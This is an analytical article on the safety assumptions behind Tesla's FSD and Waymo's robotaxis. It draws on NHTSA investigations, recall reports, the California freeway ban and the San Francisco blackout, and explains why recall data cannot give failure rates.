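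Tesla evidently knew that the assumption "the cameras can see the road" would sometimes be false, since it built a monitor for that case. When the sun blinds the cameras, safety depends on two further assumptions, that the monitor detects the problem early enough and that the driver then takes over.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crash reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes in poor visibility, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The assumptions about visibility and the monitor therefore both failed.

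The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla later estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not necessarily mean that it would have prevented those three, and the estimate implies that it would have made no difference to the other six.

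The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A company cannot search its recordings for crashes in glare unless it has consistently labelled them for that condition.

### An audit by letter

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and on 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is close to a model audit of environmental assumptions. The seventh request asks Tesla to sort conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust by what the system does in them:

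- conditions that may reduce its ability to detect and plan a path
- conditions that it recognises and drives through
- conditions that it recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver
- conditions that it cannot recognise

For the third group, Tesla must also report four time intervals: from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision whether to stay engaged, from first detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to the handover. At motorway speed, a car travels about 30 metres during each second of delay.

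The fourth group is the hardest to answer, because Tesla can list only the conditions in which it has seen its monitor fail. Even a partial list would be useful, because each entry is an assumption the driver has to check without help from the car. If Tesla answered "none", NHTSA could compare that answer with the nine crashes.

NHTSA also requests the evidence behind the answers. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with measured severities such as the visibility range. It asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the monitor's training and test data contained, and how many true and false alarms the monitor raised. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether the monitor misses more real cases as a result.

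Even a monitor that detects glare perfectly is of little use if the driver misses its alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the changes affected drivers' ability to respond.

NHTSA also quotes fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Read literally, these statements describe an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes no weather, so the monitor would have nothing to detect. Tesla's website gives a more limited description in smaller print, stating that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

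Tesla addresses glare with a technique it calls direct photon counting, which it described in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had the technique or since when. In the July letter, it asks for test results and everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of cameras alone. The document is not public. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 快科技 that relays a report by the website Electrek, adds that Musk privately conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no good enough radar was available. This account is third-hand and needs confirming.

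Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and each failure to answer could bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day. Neither a reply nor a decision by NHTSA appears to have been made public by early December. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, so drivers may never see the list of conditions that the monitor cannot recognise.

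### Seven thousand dark signals

Waymo runs driverless taxis, which remote staff can advise when the software is unsure. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had anticipated dark signals and written a rule to treat those junctions as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

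But a car may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over. The company said the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

The failed assumption was about the fleet as a whole. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 remote staff each take half a minute per request, so they can answer 100 a minute. On a normal day, each of 800 cars sends one request per 40 minutes of driving, or 20 requests a minute in total. If the cars run into difficulties independently, requests will almost never reach 100 a minute.

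In a blackout, each car meets a dark signal every few minutes and asks once in every four minutes of driving. With no waiting, that would make 200 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer. A waiting car does not send new requests, so the queue stops growing at some point. If $N$ is the number of cars, $\mu$ the number of answers a minute and $T$ the driving time between requests, the wait $W$ settles at

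$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - T = \frac{800}{100} - 4 = 4 \text{ minutes}.$$

Half the cars are then stopped at any moment, many of them at junctions. No test of a single car at a dark signal could reveal this, because a single car would receive an answer in half a minute.

Doubling the staff or halving the requests would just about clear the queue. Waymo chose to reduce the requests by sending its cars information about regional power outages, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This removes the bottleneck but also some of the human checks, so it is safe only if those checks rarely corrected a mistake. Waymo has the data to determine how often they did, but it published neither that rate nor the number of delayed requests, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 crossings.

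The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, had considered other explanations, such as a loss of mobile communications or cars that rejected the staff's advice. Smith also suggested that companies may lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some robotaxis were blocking others that day, and a system that handles each car separately cannot work out which one to move first.

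Before the jams, Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote staff, and in late 2024 a US government advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies. Smith also argues that the jams are relevant to how the system is classified. If a car waiting for advice stops in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably put it at level 3 of the SAE scale instead of level 4, which requires a car to reach a safe state without human help.

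### A car that detected the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads.

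Detection worked in this case, unlike in most of Tesla's crashes. The faulty assumption was that driving slowly is a safe enough response when the depth is uncertain. The report does not explain why the cars behaved this way on faster roads. One possible reason is that the designers had to weigh the danger of driving on against the risk of being hit from behind after stopping.

Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooded high-speed roads from the cars' "approved scope of operation", its term for something close to an ODD. The permanent remedy was still in development. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA listed the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report, so it evidently did not accept the smaller scope as a permanent remedy.

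The next storms tested the response on slower streets, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The car was right to stop, as the one in San Antonio should have done, but stopping relied on the assumption that a stationary car does little harm.

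Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. On Sunday 22 November, San Francisco's mayor announced that the company would stop service from Monday, ahead of forecast rain and exceptionally high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A forecast gives hours of warning rather than the seconds a camera gives, but pausing the whole service also takes cars off streets that never flood.

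### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone cases are the clearest record of a repair that did not last. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

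According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the May events may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. A monitor that checks only whether the car has recognised the cones would miss the second cause, because the software could recognise them and still drive between them to avoid something else.

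Waymo first filed the report on 17 June, promising software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but giving little detail. The July version is more specific. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance possible for cars that enter a construction zone. The remote assistance needs to be checked against the lesson of the blackout, because seven cars had entered closed lanes on one day and might all need help at once.

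Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, returned to freeways from 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. In the autumn, its cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November, before the last three incidents, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

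Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) follows the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in dating an incursion by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. There may have been a second group of three cars on 9 November, or only one group with a wrong date. If three cars did enter a closure on 9 November, the latest update had failed within three days. If all the incursions happened before 6 November, they are evidence against the June update but not against the latest one.

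On 6 November a Waymo car also tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Five days later the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". A DMV spokesperson said the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the events of May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrections and proves that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

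Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the remedy was still in development, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

### Assumptions inside the software

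In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses because of a change in their own software, rather than a change to the road such as a flood, blackout or construction work. The cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had caused no known problems. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was correctly waiting for a bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

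In effect, the old rule relied on the prediction component not mistaking a stopped school bus for one about to move. The surroundings had not changed, so comparing old and new camera images would not have revealed the fault. Waymo's engineers found it by investigating a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, which they traced to the interaction between the two components, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of twelve traffic citations and no collisions.

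A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Even a much lower incident rate after the correction could have produced this majority, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before it was corrected, while nearly a year had passed since. The later incidents show that the cars still pass stopped buses, perhaps for a different reason.

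The second recall of 19 November 2026 concerns a Waymo car that followed the signals of a police officer directing traffic until something briefly hid the officer from view. A collision followed. Presumably the software assumed that an officer's instruction lasts only as long as the officer can be detected. Waymo had completed the software update by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Restricting the cars or repairing the software

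Waymo used both restrictions and software repairs, which fail in different ways. Restrictions can be imposed quickly. Waymo imposed one on the day of the flood and another on the day after the May construction events, but the software repair for the construction events began 29 days after they occurred. Restrictions are also easy to check, because a driverless car that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software.

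Narrower restrictions are less certain because they depend on information about the world. The flood restriction replaces the assumption that the car responds safely to water on a fast road with the assumption that fast roads flood only at the times and places the company has excluded. A burst water main on a dry day would make the second assumption false. Similarly, a map of planned closures does not show a lane that a road crew closes after an accident. These assumptions about forecasts and road authorities may still be easier to test than the assumptions about software that they replace.

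Restrictions also reduce service, and they can move a risk instead of removing it. If a freeway ban sends trips onto city streets, the cars meet more pedestrians and junctions, and some passengers will drive themselves instead. Whether the ban makes people safer overall depends on figures that neither the DMV nor Waymo has published.

Showing that a repair works takes far more evidence than resuming service does. To be 95% confident that a repaired car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it meets, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry. Nine days passed between the first software updates and the return to freeways in June, so most of the evidence must have come from earlier recordings, simulation and supervised tests.

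It is probably better to restrict the scope first, then make the repair, and then widen the scope in steps, with a stated number of closures for each step and a result that would stop the process. Waymo restricted the scope and made a repair. The filings contain no such schedule for widening it, although the company may have one internally. Since November it has continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. These tests can provide the evidence needed for each step while the specialists are there to prevent an incursion.

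Either remedy is harder for Tesla to apply. Waymo owns its cars and can take all of them off the freeways in an afternoon. Tesla has sold millions of cars to people who expect FSD to work, in Tesla's words, "wherever it's available". Tesla could prevent FSD from engaging when the sun is low and ahead, but this would require a stated limit on glare and a monitor that detects it, and NHTSA is investigating Tesla's monitor.

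### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regards its crash record as its best evidence in response to these cases. It reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. By December 2025, they had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. If these figures are even roughly right, replacing human drivers with these cars prevents many injuries, which is a serious argument against broad bans.

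Waymo stops its service in bad storms, when people keep driving, so a fair comparison must exclude those hours from the human figures. The human figures must also match Waymo's streets and speeds. Waymo says that its human benchmarks are statistically comparable, but it has an interest in the result, so independent researchers should check the comparison.

A correct average can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose that over the same distance on the same roads, human drivers have 100 serious crashes, one of them in a construction zone, and Waymo's cars have five, three of them in construction zones. Waymo's cars are then 95% safer overall but three times as dangerous in construction zones. Nothing suggests that this is the true pattern, since none of the reported incursions caused a collision, which is also why they hardly affect the crash record. The DMV acted on the danger to construction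 workers before anyone was hurt, whereas crash statistics include such a danger only after it has caused a crash.

Smith mostly criticises Waymo's lack of openness, and wants the company to explain after each event what happened and why, what it does not yet know, and when it has made the promised changes. Smith also points out that firefighters and police in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the technology with their time, which crash rates do not include. Two federal agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, are investigating a more serious event, a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

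### Why recalls give no failure rates

Recall reports are a poor basis for estimating how often automated cars fail, since a report exists because something went wrong. The reported share of vehicles with the defect can also mislead. All four of Waymo's reports from December 2025 to July 2026 give it as 100%, which means that every listed vehicle had the affected software, not that every one drove into a flood or past a bus.

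Waymo reported 13 entries into construction zones in spring 2026 and 11 into closed lanes in autumn, after a repair in June. The autumn entries mean the repair was incomplete, but we can't tell whether it lowered the rate of entry, because the reports don't give the number of closures the cars met. Suppose the cars met 2,000 closures in spring, so that they entered 0.65% of them. If they met 10,000 in autumn, the rate fell to 0.11%. If they met 1,000, it rose to 1.1%.

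The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, probably because several cars with the same software reached the same closure, so they may be closer to three independent failures than to 13. The number of closures matters more than the number of cars for estimating how often the software will fail at a new closure, but every car that enters a closure adds to the risk for the workers there.

Comparisons between companies are weaker still, because a company that monitors its cars closely will find more faults and file more recalls than one that doesn't. Waymo identified the first school-bus event, which led to no citation, through its own field monitoring, while gaps in Tesla's labelling may have hidden some crashes. A company may therefore have few recalls because its cars are safe, because they have driven few miles, or because its records are poor.

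NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of the missing data, the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. This would not be enough to judge the visibility monitor, because it doesn't show how many miles were driven in poor visibility. If Tesla's cars had driven three billion miles with FSD during the period of the nine crashes, the overall rate would be one such crash per 333 million miles. If only 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be one per 3.3 million miles, a hundred times higher. To calculate the actual rate in those conditions, Tesla would need recordings labelled by visibility, including recordings of drives without a crash.
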